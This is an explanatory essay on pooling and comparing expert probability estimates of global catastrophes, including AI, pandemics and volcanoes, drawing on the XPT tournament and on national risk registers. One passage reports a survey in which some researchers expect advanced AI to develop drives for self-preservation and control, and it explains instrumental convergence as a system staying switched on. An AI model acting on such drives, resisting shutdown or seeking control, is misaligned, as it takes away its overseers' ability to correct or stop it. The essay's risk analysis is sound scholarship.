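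Percentiles can be averaged only for quantities, so the five AI experts would have to give ranges, for example for the death toll of the worst AI disaster by 2100. The pooled range is about as wide as a typical expert's. This makes sense if the experts are equally unsure and their ranges differ only by small shifts up or down. When they differ by orders of magnitude, the result depends heavily on whether the death tolls or their logarithms are averaged. If the experts' 95th percentiles are 10,000, 100,000, 10 million, 2 billion and 6 billion deaths, the average is 1.6 billion, which implies more than a 5% chance of at least 800 million deaths. Averaging the logarithms gives about 10 million, which implies less than a 5% chance of that many deaths.

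Averaging experts' percentiles tends to produce overconfident results. Colson and Cooke explain that it amounts to taking a harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities at matching percentiles, and a harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number. For example, 0.01 and 0.99 have a harmonic mean of about 0.02, compared with about 0.1 for the geometric mean and 0.5 for the arithmetic mean. Bamber and colleagues tested the method on 33 studies, and in nine of them it failed the calibration test even at the 0.1% level.

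### Why the experts might disagree

The right pooling rule depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for cases where one expert has already taken into account everything the others know, but the analyst can't tell which expert. In that case, each of the five AI answers has a one in five chance of being the right one, so the pooled probability is their mean, 12.2%.

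The mean also suits decisions about spending, because the expected benefit of prevention is proportional to the probability of the disaster. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a programme that cut the AI risk by a tenth would save an expected 9.8 million lives if the risk is 12.2%, but 800,000 if it is 1%. A government that thinks the most worried expert might be right shouldn't disregard that possibility because four others gave lower estimates.

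A reader of the same essay objected with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10, so the mean is about 1 in 100, which makes tickets look like a bargain. Another reader replied with a case where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine calculate how rarely the sequence would occur by chance, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. The ten estimates could be identical in both cases, so nobody can choose a pooling rule from the numbers alone.

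The geometric mean of odds does better if the people who give extreme answers know more. One reader simulated experts who watch the same evidence build up but stop at different, random times. Those who stop later tend to give probabilities closer to 0 or 1, and the geometric mean gives them more influence because it averages the logarithms of the odds. Readers also cited results from Metaculus, where the geometric mean of odds and the median consistently beat the arithmetic mean on yes-or-no questions. Those results are useful evidence about ordinary forecasts, but they can't show whether an AI expert who says 0.01% knows more than one who says 10%.

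*Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, studies two people who start with the same beliefs about a biased coin and then watch different tosses. One sees 70 heads in 100 and the other sees 30 in another 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200, so they should think the coin is roughly fair. If they take the arithmetic mean of their probabilities for each possible bias, they conclude that it is probably biased one way or the other. If they take the geometric mean, they correctly conclude that the coin is roughly fair, but only with the confidence of someone who has seen 100 tosses instead of 200.

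This result supports geometric pooling for AI less than it seems to, because it concerns probabilities for hypotheses about the coin. AI panels usually give a probability for a single event, which is more like the next toss. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that, for the next toss, pooling the hypotheses geometrically often gives the same answer as taking the arithmetic mean of the two predictions. Suppose one engineer sees a part fail once in 100 tests, another sees it fail 19 times in another 100, and both started by treating every failure rate as equally likely. They put the chance of failure in the next test at 2.0% and 19.6%. Someone with the same starting assumption who had seen all 200 tests would say 10.4%. The arithmetic mean of the engineers' estimates is 10.8%, while the geometric mean of odds is 6.5%.

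Sometimes no average of the experts' probabilities is right. If two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence and each arrive at 25%, someone with both pieces of evidence should assign a probability of 10%. If they had started at 10% and each risen to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%. An analyst who asks AI experts only for their final probabilities can't tell these cases apart. Asking what they believed before they studied the subject and what changed their minds would help.

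The median best summarises what a typical expert thinks, and it is safest when some respondents may have misread the question, but it works badly for a panel with two camps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, 11 sceptics finished with a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and 11 concerned participants with a median of 20%. Pooling these two figures gives 10.1% with the arithmetic mean and 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds, and neither is close to what a typical member of either camp believed. If the two camps' answers don't overlap, the median of all 22 lies in the gap between them, and one extra participant would move it to the nearest answer in that person's camp.

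Expert disagreement about AI looks more like a conflict between theories than scattered measurements of the same thing. This favours using the arithmetic mean for spending decisions and reporting the median beside it to show a typical panel member's view. But the mean is reliable only if the panel has a good mix of people, because adding a few very worried or very sceptical members can change it a lot.

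### Many respondents, few independent judgements

Averaging reduces error when people make different mistakes, but not when they share them. Suppose every expert's error has the same typical size and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The average of n experts is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If experts' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, 80 experts provide as much information as 3.2 independent ones, and the 2,778 respondents to the AI Impacts survey would provide as much as 3.3. The equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people answer. Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because that would require knowing the right answer.

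The confidence intervals that surveys publish allow for a different choice of respondents but not for a mistake the respondents all share. This is true of Saeri and colleagues' interval and of the XPT superforecasters' 95% interval for extinction from any cause. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results noticed that the superforecasters' upper limit was only twice their lower one.

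Experts often rely on the same sources. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster objected that this was just one philosopher's opinion. If ten experts base their forecasts on that book, averaging them counts Ord's judgement ten times.

Shared training can have a similar effect. Superforecasters learn to start from past frequencies and to expect slow change, which works well on most questions but led them as a group to underestimate AI progress. On the XPT questions settled by mid-2025, taking the median removed many individual errors, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the median forecasts beat a rule that predicts no change, and no evidence that they beat a rule that extends the current trend.

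Experts recruited through one community are more likely to share reading and training, and about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. These experts know the subject well, but many of them know each other, read the same authors and chose their work because they were already worried.

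The participants were also self-selected. About 500 people applied for the 80 expert places, and Karger calls the result "a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Their absence probably raised the superforecasters' estimates. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away, which would have lowered the experts' estimates. If both are true, the gap between the groups is wider than the XPT found.

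According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suggests that experts who joined such an unusual project, and stayed, may be more open to unorthodox ideas than their colleagues, and therefore more willing to accept arguments for extreme risks. Nobody has tested this, but organisers could do so by adding a short personality questionnaire. They could also compare the first forecasts of people who stayed with those of people who left.

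### Why argument did not bring the XPT's forecasters together

If the disagreement came mainly from missing information, months of discussion should have reduced it. The XPT's organisers expected the groups to converge, and paid participants for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger puts little weight even on this change, because the participants influenced one another and AI was in the news at the time. The groups were further apart on nearer dates, and the experts' final median for extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'.

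Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions whose answers would come too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. This fits their finding that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

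Some participants blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and no longer remembering the details well by then. Others wanted calls or smaller teams. A better format might have helped a little, but participants in the later adversarial collaboration held video calls and still barely converged.

Karger gives several possible reasons why the XPT's forecasts were also correlated across hazards. Forecasters may differ in how fragile they think civilisation is, or some may be too pessimistic or too optimistic about everything. Some may also expect advances in AI to increase the danger from weapons and germs, which would connect the risks themselves. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

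*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks for the beliefs behind the disagreement about AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

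The clusters were also linked to what people had read. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

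The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, instead of the other way round. Field gave respondents one of four short texts at random, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Their views changed little, and by about the same amount whichever text they read. Five minutes of reading is far less than years of study, but the result doesn't support the idea that explaining the basic arguments would end the dispute.

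Only 10% of those invited took part in Field's survey, and most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. An analyst could still use the two clusters by asking the panel Field's questions and reporting a pooled probability for each cluster. Readers could then decide how much weight to give each view, instead of accepting the mix of views the organisers happened to recruit.

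### Linking panels on different hazards

Hazards are harder to compare when a different panel estimates each one, because the panels may use numbers differently. Suppose a panel of AI experts gives 3% for AI and would give 0.3% for volcanoes, while a panel of volcanologists gives 0.05% for volcanoes and would give 0.5% for AI. Both panels think AI is ten times as dangerous. But if the analyst asks each panel only about its own subject, AI appears 60 times as dangerous.

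In the XPT, this kind of difference was large enough to reverse a ranking. The table shows median probabilities of human extinction by 2100:

| Cause | Specialists in that hazard | Superforecasters | Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

An analyst who took each figure from the relevant specialists would rank pathogens above nuclear war. The superforecasters, who answered for every hazard, thought nuclear war six times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction. The biorisk specialists may know something that the superforecasters don't, or they may be more pessimistic in general than the nuclear specialists. The different procedure for pathogens may also have contributed to the difference.

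The simplest solution is to have one panel estimate every hazard. If a panelist tends to give high or low numbers, that tendency affects all of their estimates and largely cancels out when the analyst divides one by another. A particular worry about AI doesn't cancel out, so it still matters who is on the panel. The main drawback is that few people understand both volcanology and machine learning, so the panel will need good briefings and a lot of time.

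A single panel also lets the analyst pool each person's ratio of one risk to another, but the arithmetic mean is unsuitable for this because the result depends on which risk is divided by which. Suppose the same five people had given both lists in the opening example, in the order shown. Their ratios of AI risk to volcano risk would be about 0.3, 2.5, 20, 167 and 625, with a mean of 163. If the analyst divided volcano risk by AI risk instead, the mean would be 0.69, which makes the two hazards look almost equal. The median puts AI risk at 20 times volcano risk either way. The list of ratios also shows that one of the five thinks volcanoes are more dangerous.

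Another option is to keep the specialist panels and add a bridging group whose members answer for all the hazards. If they are all outsiders and the analyst rescales each panel to match them, the final ratio is just the outsiders' own, and the specialists' answers don't affect it. A better bridging group would be several members of each panel who also answer the other panel's questions, which would reveal the tenfold agreement in the example above.

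Sharing members between panels is practical even on a large scale. The World Health Organization spread 72 experts over 134 overlapping panels for its study of foodborne disease. But specialists then have to answer some questions outside their field. The correction also assumes that someone who gives high numbers for one hazard does so for all of them. If the biorisk specialists gave high estimates because they understand pathogens better, adjusting their figures downwards would discard the knowledge that the organisers recruited them for.

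A more direct way to check how the panels use small numbers is to ask both the same calibration questions about risks with known rates, such as an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. When Karger asked Rodriguez this question during their interview, Rodriguez first guessed below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. If the AI panel typically overstated such risks tenfold and the volcano panel did not, the analyst would have reason to distrust a direct comparison of their forecasts.

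These questions take little effort, and either panel can answer them without learning the other's subject. But the answers may not justify dividing the AI panel's forecasts by ten, because people who misjudge the risk of bee stings may not misjudge AI by the same factor, or even in the same direction. Karger suggests working towards the harder questions in stages, for example by asking how likely lightning will be to kill a random person 50 years from now. Forecasters can still use the past rate, but they also have to judge how technology will change it.

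## Testing whether a ranking holds up, and reporting it

A ranking of hazards depends on the choice of threshold, period, question wording, panel and pooling rule, and another careful analyst might have made each choice differently. The simplest test is to make those other choices and see whether the order changes.

The analyst should list the reasonable options for each choice in the analysis before seeing any results. Two thresholds, three end dates, two question formats, three panels and two pooling rules give 72 combinations. For each combination, the analyst recomputes the probabilities and records which hazard in each pair ranks higher. Comparing pairs is more informative than comparing whole rankings, because AI can swap places with nuclear war without changing its position relative to asteroids.

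A pair of risks that keeps its order in all 72 combinations can be reported as ranked. If the order reverses in any of them, the report should name the choice that reverses it. An order that holds in 60 of the 72 combinations does not mean an 83% probability that the order is correct, because some options are better than others and many combinations share some answers.

No survey has collected enough answers to fill all 72 combinations, but the XPT's medians cover a few. The table shows the probability for AI divided by the probability for each other hazard, so a number above 1 means AI ranks higher.

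| Outcome by 2100, and who estimated it | AI ÷ natural disasters | AI ÷ pathogens | AI ÷ nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a tenth of humanity, superforecasters | 43 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 88 | 32 | 5.1 |
| Extinction, specialists in each hazard | – | 3.0 | 5.5 |

AI ranks far above natural disasters in both rows that include them. It also ranks above pathogens throughout, but a ratio of 1.2 is too close to 1 to mean much. Whether AI ranks above nuclear war depends on the threshold.

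Even the first of these comparisons could reverse over a shorter period. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. If a super-eruption happens every 17,000 years and has a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, the risk over those eight years is about 0.005%, half the AI figure. If that 10% chance is instead 50%, the risk is about 0.02% and volcanoes rank above AI. The LEAP experts' more recent forecast of 0.3% by 2030 puts AI well above both volcano estimates.

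Mengesha and colleagues ran a similar test on government capabilities for handling AI crises. They ranked the capabilities under five decision rules, such as choosing whatever helps in the most scenarios or preparing only for the worst. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules. But when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, containing an AI system's deployment came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in only 4%. The ranking is provisional because the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities.

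### How wrong the estimates would have to be

The analyst can also test how large an error in the estimates would reverse the order, which changing the method doesn't show. To do this, the analyst gives each estimate a spread, measured in powers of ten. A standard deviation of 1.0 means there is about a two-thirds chance that a much better-informed analyst's figure would be within a factor of ten of the estimate. A standard deviation of 0.3 means there is the same chance that it would be within a factor of two.

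Suppose the estimates for 2100 are 2% for AI, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and 0.05% for volcanoes, with a standard deviation of 0.3. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between them is:

log₁₀(2 ÷ 0.05) = 1.60

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is:

√(1.0² + 0.3²) = 1.04

The gap is therefore 1.53 standard deviations above zero, and a normal distribution gives a 94% probability that AI ranks higher.

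For a biological catastrophe, suppose the estimate is 1.8% with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap between this and the AI estimate is only 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.12, so the probability that AI ranks higher is 52%.

The probabilities resemble the XPT superforecasters' medians, but the spreads are assumptions. Nobody has data to show whether a spread of 1.0 is right for AI. The table shows how the 94% changes under other assumptions.

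| Change to the AI and volcano example | Probability that AI ranks higher |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Standard deviation for volcanoes is 0.7 instead of 0.3 | 91% |
| Standard deviation for AI is 2.0 instead of 1.0 | 79% |
| Estimate for AI is 0.2% instead of 2% | 72% |

The standard deviation of 0.3 for volcanoes is probably too small. Rougier and colleagues' range for the eruption rate alone implies about 0.25, which leaves little room for uncertainty about famine. But raising it to 0.7 makes little difference, so better evidence about AI would do more to settle this comparison than better research on volcanoes.

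The assumption that errors are independent also matters. If a gloomy panel triples every estimate, AI rises to 6% and volcanoes to 0.15%, but AI is still 40 times as likely:

(3 × 2%) ÷ (3 × 0.05%) = 2% ÷ 0.05% = 40

A bias that multiplies both estimates by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. If the errors in the two estimates are only partly shared, with a correlation of 0.5, the probability that AI ranks above volcanoes rises from 94% to 96%. The probability that AI ranks above a biological catastrophe stays at about 52%, because those two estimates are almost equal. But if the panel overstated only the AI risk, and by a factor of more than 40, volcanoes would actually rank above AI.

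### Reporting the strength of the evidence

Ranges help readers judge the evidence, which they can't do from two bare percentages. With the spreads above, the two-thirds ranges run from 0.2% to 20% for AI, from 0.6% to 5.7% for a biological catastrophe, and from 0.025% to 0.1% for volcanoes. The report must say that the analyst assumed the spreads, or readers will mistake the ranges for measurements.

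A simple way to report how well supported each estimate is would be to give it a confidence grade. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change grades confidence separately from likelihood, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. An analyst might grade the AI estimate "low" and the volcano estimate "medium", because geologists can count past eruptions but not the deaths an eruption would cause today. Readers may mistake low confidence for low risk, so the grade and the probability need separate columns.

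Lohn (2026) proposes two further measures, belief and plausibility, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

Lohn's example is a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The other three faces are unknown. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because up to four faces could have one. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star.

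For a catastrophe, an expert divides 100% between evidence for (C), evidence against (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

The next table keeps the probabilities from the earlier example and adds invented levels of ignorance.

| Hazard | Probability | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 90.2% |
| Biological catastrophe | 1.8% | 50% | 0.9% | 50.9% |
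| Volcanoes | 0.05% | 30% | 0.035% | 30.0% |

Biological catastrophe ranks first by Belief and AI ranks first by Plausibility, which confirms that the two have no clear order. Volcanoes come last in every column, but if ignorance about AI were 99%, Belief in an AI catastrophe would fall to 0.02%, below the figure for volcanoes.

These measures can also show what experts disagree about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptical and concerned groups gave probabilities of roughly 0.1% and 25%, about a 250-fold difference. Lohn points out that both groups could still have a Belief of 0.05%. The sceptics would then have 49.95% evidence against a catastrophe and 50% ignorance, while the concerned group would have 0.15% evidence against and 99.8% ignorance. The groups would agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is but disagree on the evidence against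 it. Nobody asked the experts about this, so it isn't known whether they do. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert puts a weight of 15% on catastrophe and another puts 20%. If the remaining weight represents ignorance in both cases, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If it represents evidence against catastrophe, the weight on both experts agreeing that there will be a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, and the weight on them conflicting is 29%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and leaves Belief at 3%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the remaining 71%, which gives a Belief of 3 ÷ 71 = 4.2%.

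The same two answers can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, which Lohn accepts is an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which AI experts rarely have. The extra questions seem more useful than the extra arithmetic, because an expert's stated level of ignorance is also a judgement, and almost any poorly understood danger can have a Plausibility close to 100%.

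### National risk assessments

Governments already put very different hazards on one chart. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its confidential assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to its official guide, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each, officials and outside experts describe a reasonable worst case, leaving out highly unlikely extremes, and place it on a grid with five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic, and five bands of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

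On the British risk grid, a pandemic is in the 5–25% band with a catastrophic impact. This doesn't conflict with the XPT superforecasters' 1.8% for pathogens, because the British scenario is a disease that makes up to half the population ill, while the XPT figure is for one that kills a tenth of humanity. Losing the supply of drinking water also gets the top impact score, so the grid can't show how much worse a global catastrophe would be.

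Likelihoods also cover different periods, five years for accidents and natural disasters but only two for attacks, because the threat of attack changes quickly. A 3% chance over two years is about 7% over five if the rate is constant, so an attack can fall one band lower than an equally likely accident.

The Swiss method, described in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis methodology* (2026), is more elaborate. In workshops of six to 25, experts write down their own estimates, hear the reasons for the lowest and highest, and try to agree on a value. They estimate 12 kinds of damage, which analysts convert into Swiss francs. Each death counts as 7.4 million francs, so a disaster that killed 1,000 people would count as 7.4 billion francs before any other damage was added. The chart for accidents and natural hazards plots total damage against frequency on logarithmic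 scales.

The Swiss office puts attacks on a separate chart. It considers their likelihood too hard to estimate, because attackers are unpredictable and there are too few cases for statistics. Experts instead rate an attack's plausibility from 1 to 5, based on the attackers' intent and ability and on how feasible the attack is. (This is different from Lohn's Plausibility.) The damage figures on the two charts are comparable, but the office says frequency and plausibility can't be compared with each other.

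After the separate workshops, experts met to compare all the hazards and could move each rating by at most one unit. This is a practical way to catch a panel that uses numbers differently from the others. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis* (2026) summarises the results, in which pandemics and electricity shortages pose the greatest risks to Switzerland.

Neither government's chart can settle how AI compares with other global catastrophes. The British guide classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that does gradual damage, and officials assess such risks by a separate method. They must still consider how AI could worsen the sudden emergencies on the British chart, such as cyberattacks. When asked about adding loss-of-control scenarios to the next register, the minister replied in writing that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk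 (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The likelihood scale could include AI, since the LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030 would fall in the 0.2–1% band. However, Mengesha and colleagues report that the underlying British assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and anything less likely than once in 100,000 years. A super-eruption that killed a tenth of humanity would also be excluded, at about once in 170,000 years on the earlier illustrative figures.

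Switzerland analysed 44 hazards in detail. The Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz's *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), the same office's main report in German, discusses AI in its outlook, as part of a technological trend that brings opportunities and worsens some existing dangers. An AI catastrophe would be hard to place on the Swiss charts, because misuse by terrorists would belong with the attacks and an accidental loss of control with the accidents.

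The Swiss analysts also evaluate a major scenario for each hazard rather than the most extreme one, because extreme events could dominate the priorities without helping anyone plan for emergencies. The highest class for deaths starts at 10,000, and the analysts count it as 17,000 if an expert names only the class. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the Swiss population, about 900,000 people, would fall in that same class. These choices are sensible for civil protection, but they exclude the events that a comparison of global catastrophes is about.

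### Whether the AI figures are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the best-known case against using these figures at all. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. A probability deserves weight in policy only if it rests on similar past events, a tested theory, or forecasters with proven skill at that kind of question.
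2. No past event is similar enough to an AI catastrophe to supply a rate.
3. No tested theory predicts how likely one is.
4. Nobody can measure forecasters' skill at predicting such a rare event.
5. Governments need reasons that the public can examine before they restrict what people do.

They conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities and should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

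The lack of past events similar to an AI catastrophe is hard to dispute. The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the future systems that worry people.

The lack of a theory is nearly as clear. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) favour quantitative models of AI risk but say developers have no complete blueprint of how their systems work inside. They warn that capability test scores are an input to a risk estimate and can't replace one.

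In the XPT, accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, which supports the critics on forecasting skill. Pooling forecasts doesn't help if nobody on the panel has relevant evidence. Shendruk describes this as "turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number".

Harford has a different objection, that even an accurate probability is not enough to plan with. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have saved the company from a bad strategy. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 2% would still not know whether to guard against engineered viruses, cyberattacks or a loss of control.

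Much of this also applies to engineered pandemics.

| Premise | AI | Engineered pandemic | Super-eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No similar past events | Applies | Applies to the release; natural pandemics are a partial guide to the harm | Applies to the deaths, but not to the eruption |
| No tested theory | Applies | Applies to people's intentions, but less to how disease spreads | Applies to famine and social collapse, but less to the cooling |
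| No measurable forecasting skill | Applies | Applies | Applies to the deaths |
| Need for public reasons | Applies | Applies | Applies, though preparations restrict few people |

Anyone who rejects the AI figures on these grounds should also distrust a precise probability for an engineered pandemic and the famine part of a volcano estimate. The Swiss office makes a similar argument about attacks, but it replaces the probability with a coarser rating rather than concluding that officials should ignore them.

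### Replies to the objection

One reply is that decisions imply a probability anyway. Suppose a safety rule would cost $80 billion and cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people and the government values each life at $1 million, the loss would be $800 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if:

probability × 0.1 × $800 trillion > $80 billion

This is true whenever the probability is above 0.1%. A government that accepts the other numbers but rejects the rule is acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if it never states a figure.

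The calculation also shows how precise the probability estimate needs to be. The LEAP experts' medians for 2050 were 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. Both exceed the break-even probability for an $80 billion rule, so the choice between them doesn't affect that decision. If the rule cost $2.4 trillion, the break-even probability would be 3%, and the choice would determine whether the rule was worth its cost.

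But a government may reject the rule because it doubts that the rule would work, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some restrictions on AI could increase the risk. With losses this large, even a one-in-a-million guess can seem to justify a costly policy. And although every decision implies a probability, a survey can't necessarily supply a good one.

Another reply is that a rough ranking can be right even if the numbers are wrong. In the worked example, AI stays above volcanoes unless the ratio between the two estimates is too high by a factor of more than 40. This should persuade someone who thinks the experts know a little about AI risk and might be wrong by a factor of ten, but it can't persuade someone who thinks their answers contain no information, because the 2% and its spread both come from judgement. The reply also doesn't extend to the comparison with engineered pandemics, where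 even a small error could reverse the order.

Governments could try to avoid probabilities altogether. Mengesha and colleagues describe many possible AI crises and ask which capabilities would help in most of them, without estimating how likely any crisis is. They also give an example of a correct ranking that wasn't enough. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

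This approach still depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios used by the US emergency agency involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Weighting every scenario equally also gives a far-fetched one as much influence as a likely one.

Touzet and colleagues compared safety regulation in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five use probabilities for the general level of risk but require firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They want the same for AI but say AI systems are currently too opaque for strong guarantees.

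The objection is right that nobody should treat 2% as a measurement, or let a costly policy depend on whether the figure is 2% or 3%. But governments can still use the figures when a policy would be worthwhile even if the risk were far below most estimates, because that decision needs only a rough idea of the risk.

### A checklist for published comparisons

| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
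| Outcome | One figure counts extinction, and another counts large numbers of deaths, financial losses or a loss of control |
| Period | A yearly rate stands beside a probability by 2100, or one figure has no deadline |
| Event or deaths | The chance of an eruption stands beside the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity |
| Overlap | Nobody says where a virus designed with AI's help belongs |
| Prevention | The AI figure allows for future safeguards, but the natural rate doesn't |
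| Panel | Different people estimated each hazard, or most of them came from one community |
| Response | The report doesn't say how many people declined or dropped out |
| Wording | Respondents answered in whole percentages, or saw other people's estimates first |
| Track record | The experts answered no calibration questions, or only questions far from the subject |
| Pooling | The report gives a mean without a median, or the order changes between them |
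| Evidence | The report doesn't separate what researchers counted from what they judged |
| Robustness | Nobody tested other reasonable choices, or said how large an error would reverse the order |
| Retelling | The outcome, deadline or conditions differ from those in the original source |
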